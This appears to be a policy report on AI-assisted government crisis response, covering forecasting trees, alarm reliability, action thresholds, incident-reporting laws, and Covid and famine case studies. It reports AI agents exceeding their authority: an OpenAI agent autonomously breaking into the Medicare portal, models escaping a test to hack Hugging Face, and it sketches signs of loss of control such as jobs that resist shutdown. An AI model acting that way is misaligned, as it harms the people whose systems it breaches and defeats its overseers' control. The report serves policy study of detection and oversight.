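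At least one person has therefore always approved the result. Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three cases. The first person and the model may both be right, which has probability *hm*. The first person may be right and the model wrong, with the second person siding correctly with the first, which has probability *h*(1 − *m*)*h*. Or the first person may be wrong and the model right, with the second person siding with the model, which has probability (1 − *h*)*mh*. Together these come to

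*h*² + 2*hm*(1 − *h*).

The natural comparison is a majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time, as assumed in the table, the vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time and needs 2.42 people on average.

| Model alone is right | Tree is right | People needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.42 |
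| 80% | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| 90% | 86.8% | 1.34 |

When the model is as good as one person, the tree matches the vote and uses about 40 per cent less of people's time. When the model is slightly better than that, the tree beats both the vote and the model. Once the model is right more than about 84 per cent of the time, involving people makes the result worse than the model's own answer.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of judgements, two of them about world events. They converted every probability to a yes or no and worked out which answer the tree would have produced for each combination of people and model.

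On 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where the model was a statistical one, the tree was right 10.4 percentage points more often than a three-person vote (95 per cent interval 8.4 to 12.3) and used 28 per cent fewer human judgements. On 422 questions from ForecastBench, where the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was given the market price if one existed, the gain was 4.5 points (2.8 to 6.3). The tree even beat votes of 15 people, probably because people tend to make the same mistakes.

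However, the model alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets, so if only average accuracy mattered, a government would do better to leave such questions to the model. But governments have other reasons to keep people involved, including the law and the need for someone to be accountable for the decision. They also cannot know how accurate a model will be in a kind of crisis that has never happened, and having a person check its answers is more useful when it might do worse than expected.

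The tree is weakest when the first person and the model agree, because nobody then checks their answer. In the example with a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of cases if their mistakes are independent. If both have read the same false report, they will be wrong together more often. A government could reduce this risk by sending a sample of the answers they agree on to a second person.

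Officials can also adjust the tree to suit the harm each mistake would do. In the earlier example, disconnecting hospitals from a supplier was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 5 per cent, so the model could output "disconnect" whenever its forecast was above that figure. If it always output "disconnect", the disconnection would go ahead unless two people objected. The people should also answer "should we disconnect?" rather than "will there be an attack?", because someone who thinks an attack has a 15 per cent chance would say yes to the first and no to the second.

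### How close the tests came to a real crisis

None of these studies put senior officials under the pressure of a real emergency. The Irish trial had a one-hour limit, which is mild pressure compared with a night of crisis meetings in COBR. Payne's deadlines applied only to models. The people in the two forecasting datasets that Berger and colleagues used were members of the public recruited online, who did not have to live with the consequences of a wrong answer. The tree has only been run on old data, where the second person could not know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed. In a real office, that person would probably know and might side with the machine to be safe.

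Senior officials may use the tools differently from other staff. In the cross-government Copilot trial, an average of about 45 per cent of senior civil servants agreed with each benefit listed in the survey, compared with about 55 per cent of staff in the middle grades. The Government Digital Service found that most staff saved time drafting documents, whereas the most senior valued help with collaboration in Teams.

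The war study did include conflicting reports, but it used only public ones and tested the models without any officials. Classified intelligence could change the results in either direction. Berger and colleagues cite research arguing that people and machines combine best when each has useful information the other lacks, so an official who has read secret reports might add more than the public participants did. But officials may also give secret information too much weight because it is secret, and ignore a model that is right.

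A government could test much of this in the crisis exercises it already runs. Two teams would get the same scenario, with contradictory reports and a short deadline, and one team would also get AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong. That team would need to record its decisions before and after seeing the advice, so that the organisers could tell whether the advice changed those decisions and whether it improved them.

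## Detecting an AI emergency and coordinating the response

Forecasts and advice are of little use until someone in government knows that something is wrong. In an AI crisis, officials might find out late, because the first signs would often appear inside private companies.

### What a government could watch

The most direct evidence of an AI emergency is an incident report, an account of an AI system doing something harmful or unauthorised. The developer usually has the details first because it keeps records of what its systems did, while the victim may see only that somebody has broken in.

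Governments can get data on cyberattacks more easily. National cyber agencies monitor government networks, while security companies and network operators see attacks on everyone else. If the same new attack hit hundreds of organisations within an hour, it would be reasonable to suspect that AI was involved. But such data rarely show whether the attacker was a person, a person using AI, or an AI system acting alone.

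Capability tests can give a much earlier warning. A test might show that a new model can break into a well-defended network when its predecessor could not. Developers run these tests, and so do bodies such as AISI when a developer gives them access. A government can learn from the results what could happen, but not whether or when it will.

Unusual computing use is another possible sign, since an AI system outside human control would need chips to run on. A customer might suddenly rent thousands of them, or a job might keep running after its owner had tried to stop it. Cloud companies hold these records and can see how much computing a customer uses, but usually not what it is for. A company training a new model might show much the same pattern of use.

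A government can therefore collect some of the cyberattack data itself but needs companies' help with nearly everything else. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reached a similar view after the Medicare breach. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that developers can see their models' behaviour and emerging risks most clearly.

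Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to watch. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. Quarterly summaries might reveal a crisis that builds over a year, but they would be far too slow for one that unfolds over days.

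### Why most alarms would be false

Even with all these data, false alarms would remain a problem. Suppose an AI emergency begins in 1 week out of 1,000. A monitor catches 90 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. (These figures are invented.)

Over 100,000 weeks there would be 100 emergencies, of which the monitor would catch 90. There would also be 99,900 quiet weeks, with 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms would be real, or about 1.8 per cent. In general, if *p* is the chance of an emergency, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

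*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Officials using this monitor would get a false alarm about every five months and a real one about every 21 years, so most of them would change jobs before seeing a real one.

Catching more emergencies would hardly make the alarms more reliable. If a monitor caught every emergency but had the same rate of false alarms, still only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms matters much more. For half of the alarms to be real, the original monitor could give a false alarm in only one of about every 1,100 quiet weeks.

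A second monitor can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, two alarms sounding together would be right about 24 per cent of the time, and three about 85 per cent. However, all three would sound in only 73 per cent of emergencies. The gain also disappears if the monitors share a source, such as one security company's data.

Some emergency services make false alarms easy to check. In 2023, California's fire agency, Cal Fire, began using AI to look for smoke in pictures from more than 1,000 cameras. A staff member checks each picture the software flags. In its first two months, according to *Time* magazine, the software detected 77 fires before anyone had called 911. A suspected AI emergency is harder to check, because an official may have to ask a company for its records and then find someone who can interpret them.

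Nobody knows the error rates for detecting AI emergencies. There have been so few cases that an agency would have to estimate the detection rate by staging incidents, and a real emergency might look quite different from the staged ones.

### When to act on a warning

A warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avoid. Acting costs *C* whether or not the warning is right, while waiting costs *p* × *L* on average. The government should therefore act when

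*p* > *C*/*L*.

The 5 per cent threshold for disconnecting hospitals from a software supplier came from this rule. Cheaper steps have lower thresholds. The figures in the table below are invented, and each loss is the harm that the step itself would prevent.

| Step | Cost | Loss avoided | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in specialists and ask the company for its records | £20,000 | £20 million | 0.1% |
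| Take a few exposed systems offline overnight | £1 million | £100 million | 1% |
| Disconnect a group of hospitals from a supplier | £20 million | £400 million | 5% |
| Shut down a large data centre | £300 million | £1 billion | 30% |

A single alarm has a 1.8 per cent chance of being real, which is enough to justify the first two steps. Two independent alarms justify disconnecting the hospitals, and three justify closing the data centre. An agency could write these thresholds down in advance as triggers for each step.

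The rule depends on accurate figures. Officials should count lost credibility, such as the trust General Elazar lost after the false alarm of May 1973, as a downside of acting. If they wait for another alarm, acting will prevent less of the loss because some of the damage will already have happened. In a fast crisis, acting on weak evidence may be better than waiting for strong evidence that comes too late.

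### Two warnings in 2026

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models carried out the Medicare breach. After failing to get data from a different health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age reports that OpenAI discovered this later while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

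The 92 days before the prime minister's office heard about the breach fall into four stages, each with a different remedy.

| Stage | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 | Better monitoring of the agent or the portal |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 | A legal duty to report |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 1 | A contact point with staff on duty |
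| From then to the prime minister's office | 8 | Clearer rules on what to pass upwards |

OpenAI had its record by 12 August and may have made it earlier, so the second stage could be longer and the first shorter.

A monitoring tool could have helped most in the first stage. Members of the public do not normally create files on a server through a statistics page, so security software might well have flagged the activity the same day. Services Australia could then have repaired the flaw in June and protected the data. But it would probably have mistaken the incident for an ordinary break-in, because only OpenAI had the records showing that one of its agents had acted on its own.

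The government also had trouble recognising what it was dealing with. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it as one. PM&C found that the government's processes worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a new kind of incident like this. Because officials were unsure how new it was, they did not consider the wider consequences early on. An AI tool trained on past incidents to sort incoming reports might have made the same mistake. OpenAI used AI to help write the email, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

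In the other case, a government learned of the problem well before the public did. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had told the US government promptly and worked closely with it to agree on what to disclose and when. The companies are keeping the dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government.

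American agencies had already begun to act. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of new methods that are designed to resist quantum computers and do not share the newly found weaknesses. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, confirming that the company had also been briefed. Britain's cyber agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

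A tool that listed where each department used the affected cryptographic methods would have been more helpful here than one that watched for attacks, since an agency cannot replace cryptography that it doesn't know it has. Watching for attacks would have changed almost nothing, because there was no known attack to detect and the evidence was mathematics inside two companies.

Public communication went less smoothly. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on the post-quantum methods themselves. Two days later, the NSA warned of discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use" but gave no details, and outsiders could not tell whether these were connected to the published attack. That same day, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes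 how even experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and how cryptocurrency prices plunged. Software could have compared the drafts and warned that readers would confuse the two discoveries, but the agencies would still have had to decide how much they could safely explain.

OpenAI was involved in both cases, but it already worked closely with the American government and contacted the Australian government by emailing a public mailbox. The incidents also differed, since finding a flaw in cryptography is an achievement and breaking into a health portal is an embarrassment. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more, but voluntary reporting may well work worst for incidents that a company would rather not discuss.

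### Who has to report an AI incident

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises from AI companies. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the federal approach as self-regulatory. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Audits may reveal weak controls, but they don't give companies a way to alert officials soon after an incident.

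California, New York and Illinois go further, with laws on frontier models that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. The main duties in the US, the EU and Britain differ widely.

| Place | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No general duty on AI developers | None |
| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
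| New York (from 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU | Developers of the most capable general models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| UK | No general duty on AI developers; operators of essential services must report serious disruption | 72 hours |

California's law, SB 53, matters most for now because many of the leading companies are based there. Developers and members of the public can send confidential reports through a state website. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

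California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, for example, and deceiving the developer to get round its controls counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a computer and hurts nobody may therefore fall outside the law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not apply, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law before asking the state to strengthen it.

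The EU also defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives developers two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model. In Britain, a hospital hit by an AI cyberattack might have to report the disruption, but the company whose AI caused it would have no equivalent duty.

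A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the delay after discovery. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia but still 69 days after the breach. Even a 24-hour limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. The report would also have gone to California, whose officials might not have told Australia.

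Australia is now planning its own rules. Its government has accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider compulsory AI incident reporting with fixed deadlines. It also plans a new regulator and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, another recommendation is to explore protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses. That could encourage early reports, but officials are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by a model, which might lead a company's lawyers to advise it to say as little as possible.

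Governments also need to warn each other. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be very valuable if an American AI agent attacked a Chinese system without orders, because Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. But Washington could not explain the attack until the company behind the agent had reported it.

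### What crisis exercises have found

Exercises let officials practise for emergencies that have not happened. In *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises by RAND, participants play the president's senior national security officials in crises involving very advanced AI. One scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a large cyberattack on the US. The players do not know who is behind it and work hard to find out, because a hostile state would require quite a different response from an AI system acting alone. RAND concluded that the government should build up its technical analysis, plans and contacts before such a crisis.

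CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has run two exercises that were closer to today's incidents. The first, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for four hours to practise responding to a cyberattack involving an AI system. The second, that September, had about 150 participants. CISA used the results to write the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a guide to what companies and agencies should tell each other. The guide is voluntary, so it is most useful with companies that already want to cooperate.

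Other exercises cover the longer race to build AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. International agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust, and unexpected crises could dramatically change a game's course. These findings are the organisers' observations of people who knew they were playing, so they are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

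The Medicare breach points to the importance of recognising an attack, which an exercise could easily fail to test. If the organisers announce an AI attack at the start, nobody has to recognise one. A more realistic exercise might begin with a dull email about a software flaw, sent to a public mailbox late in the week, with no hint that it is part of the exercise. The organisers could then measure how long the email took to reach somebody who understood its importance.

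### Tools for coordinating the response

Once a government knows about an emergency, its departments need a shared account of events. An AI tool could put reports from every department into one timeline, link each claim to its source and flag contradictions. If the health department counted 12 hospitals offline and the cyber agency counted 20, staff could find out whether one of them was wrong or had counted an hour earlier. The trials of AI assistants suggest that staff need to check such tools carefully when they combine conflicting reports.

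After the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, some search teams used xView2, an AI program that compares satellite images from before and after a disaster to map damaged buildings. It works well for damage visible from above. Satellite images wouldn't show the damage from a cyberattack, so mapping it would depend on data from companies and government departments.

Tools could also help to allocate scarce staff. Suppose one specialist team can protect one of two hospitals tonight. The first has a 30 per cent chance of an attack that would cost £10 million, and the second has a 5 per cent chance of one that would cost £100 million. The expected losses are £3 million and £5 million, so the team should go to the second hospital, even though an attack there is less likely. Officials can do this by hand for two hospitals, but they would need software for 300 hospitals, 15 teams and new reports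 every hour.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to the poorest people but had no full register of who they were, so it used an AI model that estimated poverty from mobile phone records. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), Emily Aiken and colleagues found that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. The model only partly made up for the missing register, since it wrongly excluded 9 to 35 per cent more poor people than methods that relied on a complete one would have.

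Translation is probably the most mature of these uses. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a team at Microsoft built a translation system for Haitian Creole in less than five days. General models can now translate many languages without that work, which could help allies share technical warnings during a cyberattack. A person should still check any instruction where one wrong word would be dangerous, such as whether to disconnect a system or leave it running. The service also has to be available when the warning comes. In April 2025, the US National Weather Service stopped its automated translations for several weeks because a contract had lapsed.

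Assisted negotiation is much less proven. An AI mediator could ask each government privately what it needs, then draft terms that both might accept. The closest evidence comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), in which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator on groups in Britain discussing political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Unlike the participants, two governments trying to contain an AI incident might have secrets to protect and an attack under way, and each would want to know who had built the mediator.

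## Whether governments are slow because they lack information or because they lack political will

AI tools mainly supply information, so they could save a lot of time in a crisis if governments respond slowly because they don't know enough. If the reason is instead that ministers do not want to act, faster analysis would mostly lengthen the wait between the analysis and the decision.

### Where the time goes

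The binding constraint on a response is the step or shortage whose removal would shorten the whole response most. A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, gives the gain from speeding up a single step. If the step takes a share *p* of the total time and a tool makes it *s* times faster, the whole response becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose analysis takes 30 per cent of the response cycle and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole cycle is then 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times faster. Even instant analysis would make it only 1/0.7 = 1.43 times faster, because the other 70 per cent would take as long as before.

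The table applies the formula to an invented response that takes 100 hours.

| Step | Hours | Total hours if this step were ten times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 | 82 | 1.22 |
| Assess | 30 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Decide | 35 | 68.5 | 1.46 |
| Authorise | 5 | 95.5 | 1.05 |
| Act | 10 | 91 | 1.10 |

Deciding is the binding constraint here, though not by much. In the Medicare breach, the constraint was detection, because the Australian government was unaware of it for 83 of the 97 days. The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before. If lawyers draft an order while analysts are still working, a faster drafting tool may save no time. The formula also assumes that a decision will be made. If ministers refuse to act until the hospitals are full, faster analysis will not start the response any sooner.

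The benefit of saving hours depends on how fast the threat grows. If it doubles every *D* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies it by 2^(*t*/*D*). If it doubles every three days, for example, a week's delay multiplies it by 2^(7/3), or about five. The 27 hours that faster assessment saves in the table would leave such a threat 23 per cent smaller when action began. If the threat doubled every 12 hours, the same saving would leave it 79 per cent smaller, but it would still have grown about 68-fold in the remaining 73 hours. A modest speed-up therefore reduces the fastest-growing threats the most, but it is also least likely to contain them.

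### Britain's two waves of Covid-19

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on political decision-making during the pandemic. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames the slow initial response on "a lack of information and a lack of urgency". Comparing the spring of 2020 with the autumn makes the two easier to tell apart.

In early 2020, ministers lacked basic facts. Britain had too few tests and no adequate surveillance, so they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. It was not clear until 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. The health department had also given misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. According to the BBC, key advisers admitted to the Inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus spread. Better monitoring and forecasting tools might have helped with much of this.

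Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month" in the response to Covid-19. Ministers already knew enough to be alarmed. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of people would catch the virus and a great many would die, but they made no plans for a lockdown.

The UK government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry cited a model in which locking down a week earlier reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* pointed out that the model had also moved the voluntary restrictions a week earlier, so the reduction is not the effect of the earlier lockdown alone. The regulator also thought the Inquiry's executive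 summary made the figure sound too certain. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted the second criticism on the Inquiry's behalf but stood by its finding that the lockdown came a week too late.

In the model, acting a week earlier roughly halved deaths. The doubling formula would give a larger effect for a virus that doubled every three days, but it assumes that growth is constant and that the harm stops once the government acts, neither of which was true of Covid.

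By the autumn, the lack of information was much less serious. Testing had expanded, data reached ministers faster, and ministers had known for months that a second wave was likely. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, recommended a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to reduce infections. According to the Inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025), the prime minister, Boris Johnson, rejected the advice and repeatedly changed his mind in September and October about whether to tighten restrictions. SAGE had warned that the milder measures he introduced, such as a limit of six people at gatherings, were unlikely to work. A four-week lockdown began on 5 November. The Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker could have made it shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have made it unnecessary. An AI system that gave Johnson the same advice a few days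 sooner would probably not have changed much.

Wales had both problems. On 5 October, the Welsh Government received clear advice that it needed further restrictions. It did not ask for modelling of a "firebreak", the Welsh version of a circuit breaker, until 11 October, and the firebreak began on 23 October. Instant modelling could have shortened only the last 12 of the 18 days between the advice and the firebreak, because nobody asked for it in the first six.

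Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Its government could draw on the same SAGE advice as England's, which suggests that information was not the main difference between them. The comparison is rough, since the two countries differ in many other ways. Scotland was not always quick either. All four governments acted too late that winter against the Alpha variant, which spread more easily.

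Ministers may reject advice because they are weighing infections against lost schooling and jobs, not because they lack political will. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues that the presentation of statistics in Britain tended to exaggerate the risk from Covid and play down the risks of the response. A minister who believed this could have had defensible reasons for resisting a lockdown. Johnson's indecision is harder to defend, because a government that keeps changing course suffers some of the harm of each policy without getting the full benefit of either.

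Poor organisation can also waste good information. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, reports that between March and May 2020 it was unclear how scientific advice reached the ministerial groups set up to run the response. The government replaced those groups with simpler committees in May, and the chief scientific adviser found that the questions put to scientists gradually improved under the new system. Poor organisation may therefore explain some of the confusion in the spring, but it explains much less about the autumn, when the simpler committees were already in place.

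### A prediction market that analysts rarely cited

American intelligence agencies spent ten years producing good forecasts that few of their analysts used. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded in points instead of money. It collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and researchers found these more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Funding ran out in 2020. One person familiar with the market estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime.

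For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or a related forecasting programme. Most mentioned more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, and no office was in charge of them |
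| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see percentages as something they could act on |
| Doubts about efficacy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new system |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted unfamiliar methods |

Incentives and information are hard to separate in these answers, although at first the answers suggest that incentives mattered more. People who doubted the forecasts often lacked information about them. One analyst had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues without a real job. The lack of interest was also partly reasonable, because the market often covered questions that policymakers didn't have. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 per cent.

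How the market closed is better evidence about incentives. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took it over and later handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped to launch it. IARPA's job is to develop new methods, and its leaders considered running a finished system to be outside that job, so the market could close without anyone opposing it. Some staff may also have had reasons to dislike it. One interviewee suspected that middle managers were afraid of a system that would record their mistakes, and another noted that it gave junior analysts' opinions the same weight as senior analysts'.

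The percentages represent only 15, 14, 12, 2 and 2 people. Samotin and colleagues found many of these people through earlier forecasting projects, so they may not be typical of the agencies. The main question was also about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, and people asked for a remedy may focus on obstacles they think can be removed.

Interviewees' favourite remedy was a senior "champion", a powerful official who would insist on seeing the forecasts and so give analysts a reason to include them. Sixty per cent also wanted to require analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others feared that this would become a box-ticking exercise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* attributes much of the failure to internal politics and proposes that decision-makers help write the questions. *Aligning Forecasting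 Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes fitting forecasts into methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning, so that nobody has to adopt a separate system.

An AI forecasting tool would avoid some of the market's problems because it could give reasons for its forecasts, which the market did not do systematically, and answer an official's own question in minutes. It would still need an office to run it and somebody senior who wanted the answers.

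### Famine warnings in Somalia

Famine is a good test of whether better warnings lead to earlier action, because donors have spent decades improving the warnings. On 20 July 2011, the United Nations declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) notes that FEWS NET, a warning network funded by the US government, had predicted poor rains as early as August 2010. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) adds that a specific famine warning followed in March 2011.

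Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from FEWS NET and its UN-managed partner in the year before famine was declared in Somalia, but donors barely responded to them. Donors gave $309 million in the seven months to 20 July and more than that in the following month, which brought the total to $625 million. The famine probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five, according to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017).

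Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning systems to find out why such delays happen. Officials who released money for a famine that never came could damage their careers, because the "wasted" money would be easy to trace back to them. They expected much less credit for preventing a famine. The same imbalance between blame and credit might stop a minister from disconnecting hospitals on a 15 per cent chance of an attack.

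Problems within aid agencies also contributed to delay. Local staff would email a warning to headquarters and feel that they had done their duty, but the managers there might be getting 100 emails a day. In one agency, staff hesitated because they thought an emergency response would put them over budget, although the agency had funding arrangements to prevent that. Donors' foreign policy encouraged delay too, because the armed Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the famine areas and donors were anxious to keep aid out of its hands.

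Some evidence suggests that information was also a problem. Tatalovic reports in *Forecasters 'warned of Horn of Africa drought' last year* that forecasters blamed poor communication between scientists and decision-makers. UN appeals show donors how much money a country needs. ENN, which covers nutrition in emergencies, reports that agencies set the Somali appeal at $530 million in late 2010 and did not fully revise it until the end of July 2011. Recent appeals had also reflected what agencies could deliver more than what people needed. A donor who relied on the appeal alone would have seen little sign of a growing emergency.

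Somalia was also an unusually hard place to help because Al-Shabaab had banned most of the major aid organisations. More money in the spring might not have bought much food where people needed it most. But the delay was part of a long pattern. Bailey points to late responses in Ethiopia and Kenya during the same drought and in Niger in 2005, and to a 1995 book that documented the problem in five African countries. Warnings became much better over those years but responses remained late, which is fairly strong evidence that the quality of the warnings was not what limited the response. Betts found much the same with military intelligence.

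In 2011, donors in effect followed an unwritten rule of giving large sums only after a famine was declared. Donors who wait for a declaration cannot prevent a famine, because a declaration requires acute malnutrition above 30 per cent and more than 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day (FEWS NET, 2012), which is 200 deaths a day in a population of a million.

### Making the decision in advance

Bailey proposed moving the threshold earlier and agreeing on it in advance. Such a trigger needs a measurable threshold, a plan for what to do when events cross it, and money already set aside. Aid agencies call this approach anticipatory action.

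Suppose a donor sets money aside for families who live beside a river and agrees to release it if the river is forecast to rise above a certain height. The families then get cash before the flood, when they can still buy food or move their animals.

Bailey suggested that donors could pay in stages. The first warnings would release a small sum for joint planning, and further triggers would release later payments as the forecasts became more certain.

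The March 2011 famine warning in Somalia, issued four months before famine was declared, could have served as one of these triggers. But releasing aid money is much less contentious than ordering a lockdown, so triggers that work for aid might not work for lockdowns.

Still, triggers could save a lot of time. In the invented 100-hour response, a trigger that removed the need for a new decision and new authority would save 40 hours, more than even instant analysis would save, and make the response 1.67 times faster. A trigger also makes an analysis tool more useful. Assessment would take half of the remaining 60 hours, so making it ten times faster would cut the total to 33 hours. This would make the response 1.82 times faster than it was with the trigger alone, whereas the same tool makes it only 1.37 times faster when ministers still have to meet and decide.

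A trigger still requires political will, because somebody has to agree to it, pay for it and not override it when it goes off. This should be easier in a quiet year, because the harm from acting is still hypothetical and officials can defend a later false alarm by saying they followed a rule everyone had accepted. But Bailey expects donor governments to resist triggers that would reduce their power. In Somalia, donors worried about al-Shabaab might have suspended a trigger.

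Britain's exit from its last lockdown in 2021 shows that a looser arrangement can also help. According to the Inquiry, the four governments based their plans on data instead of fixed dates, and all of them followed scientific advice to delay lifting restrictions when the more infectious Delta variant appeared. No rule required the delay, but it was probably easier to announce because they had already said the timetable depended on the data.

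### A trigger for an AI crisis

Flood triggers are possible because people have measured rivers for decades. Forecasters know how often the water reaches a given height and can check their predictions every year. Nobody has a comparable record for AI crises. A trigger set to activate when "the probability of losing control of an AI system" passed 10 per cent would be almost useless, since experts would disagree about the probability and have no past events to check their estimates against.

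A better trigger would depend on something that officials can observe. The examples below are invented.

| Trigger | What starts without a new decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer confirms that its model is running on computers it does not control | A standby team of specialists joins the developer within hours | The developer may be slow to notice or admit it |
| One previously unknown method of attack hits 20 hospitals in a day | Emergency money goes to hospitals, which switch to prepared offline procedures | Hospitals may not report attacks quickly enough |
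| A test shows that a model anyone can download can break into well-defended networks | Departments repair their most exposed systems by a fixed deadline | Attackers may already have the model |

Each of these covers only one kind of emergency, so a government would need quite a few. It would also need to match the action to the strength of the evidence. Bailey suggests starting with "no regret" steps, which are worth taking even if the crisis never comes, and moving to bigger ones as the uncertainty falls. Calling in specialists and repairing old software are "no regret" steps. Shutting down a large data centre is a bigger one, so a person should probably check the evidence first.

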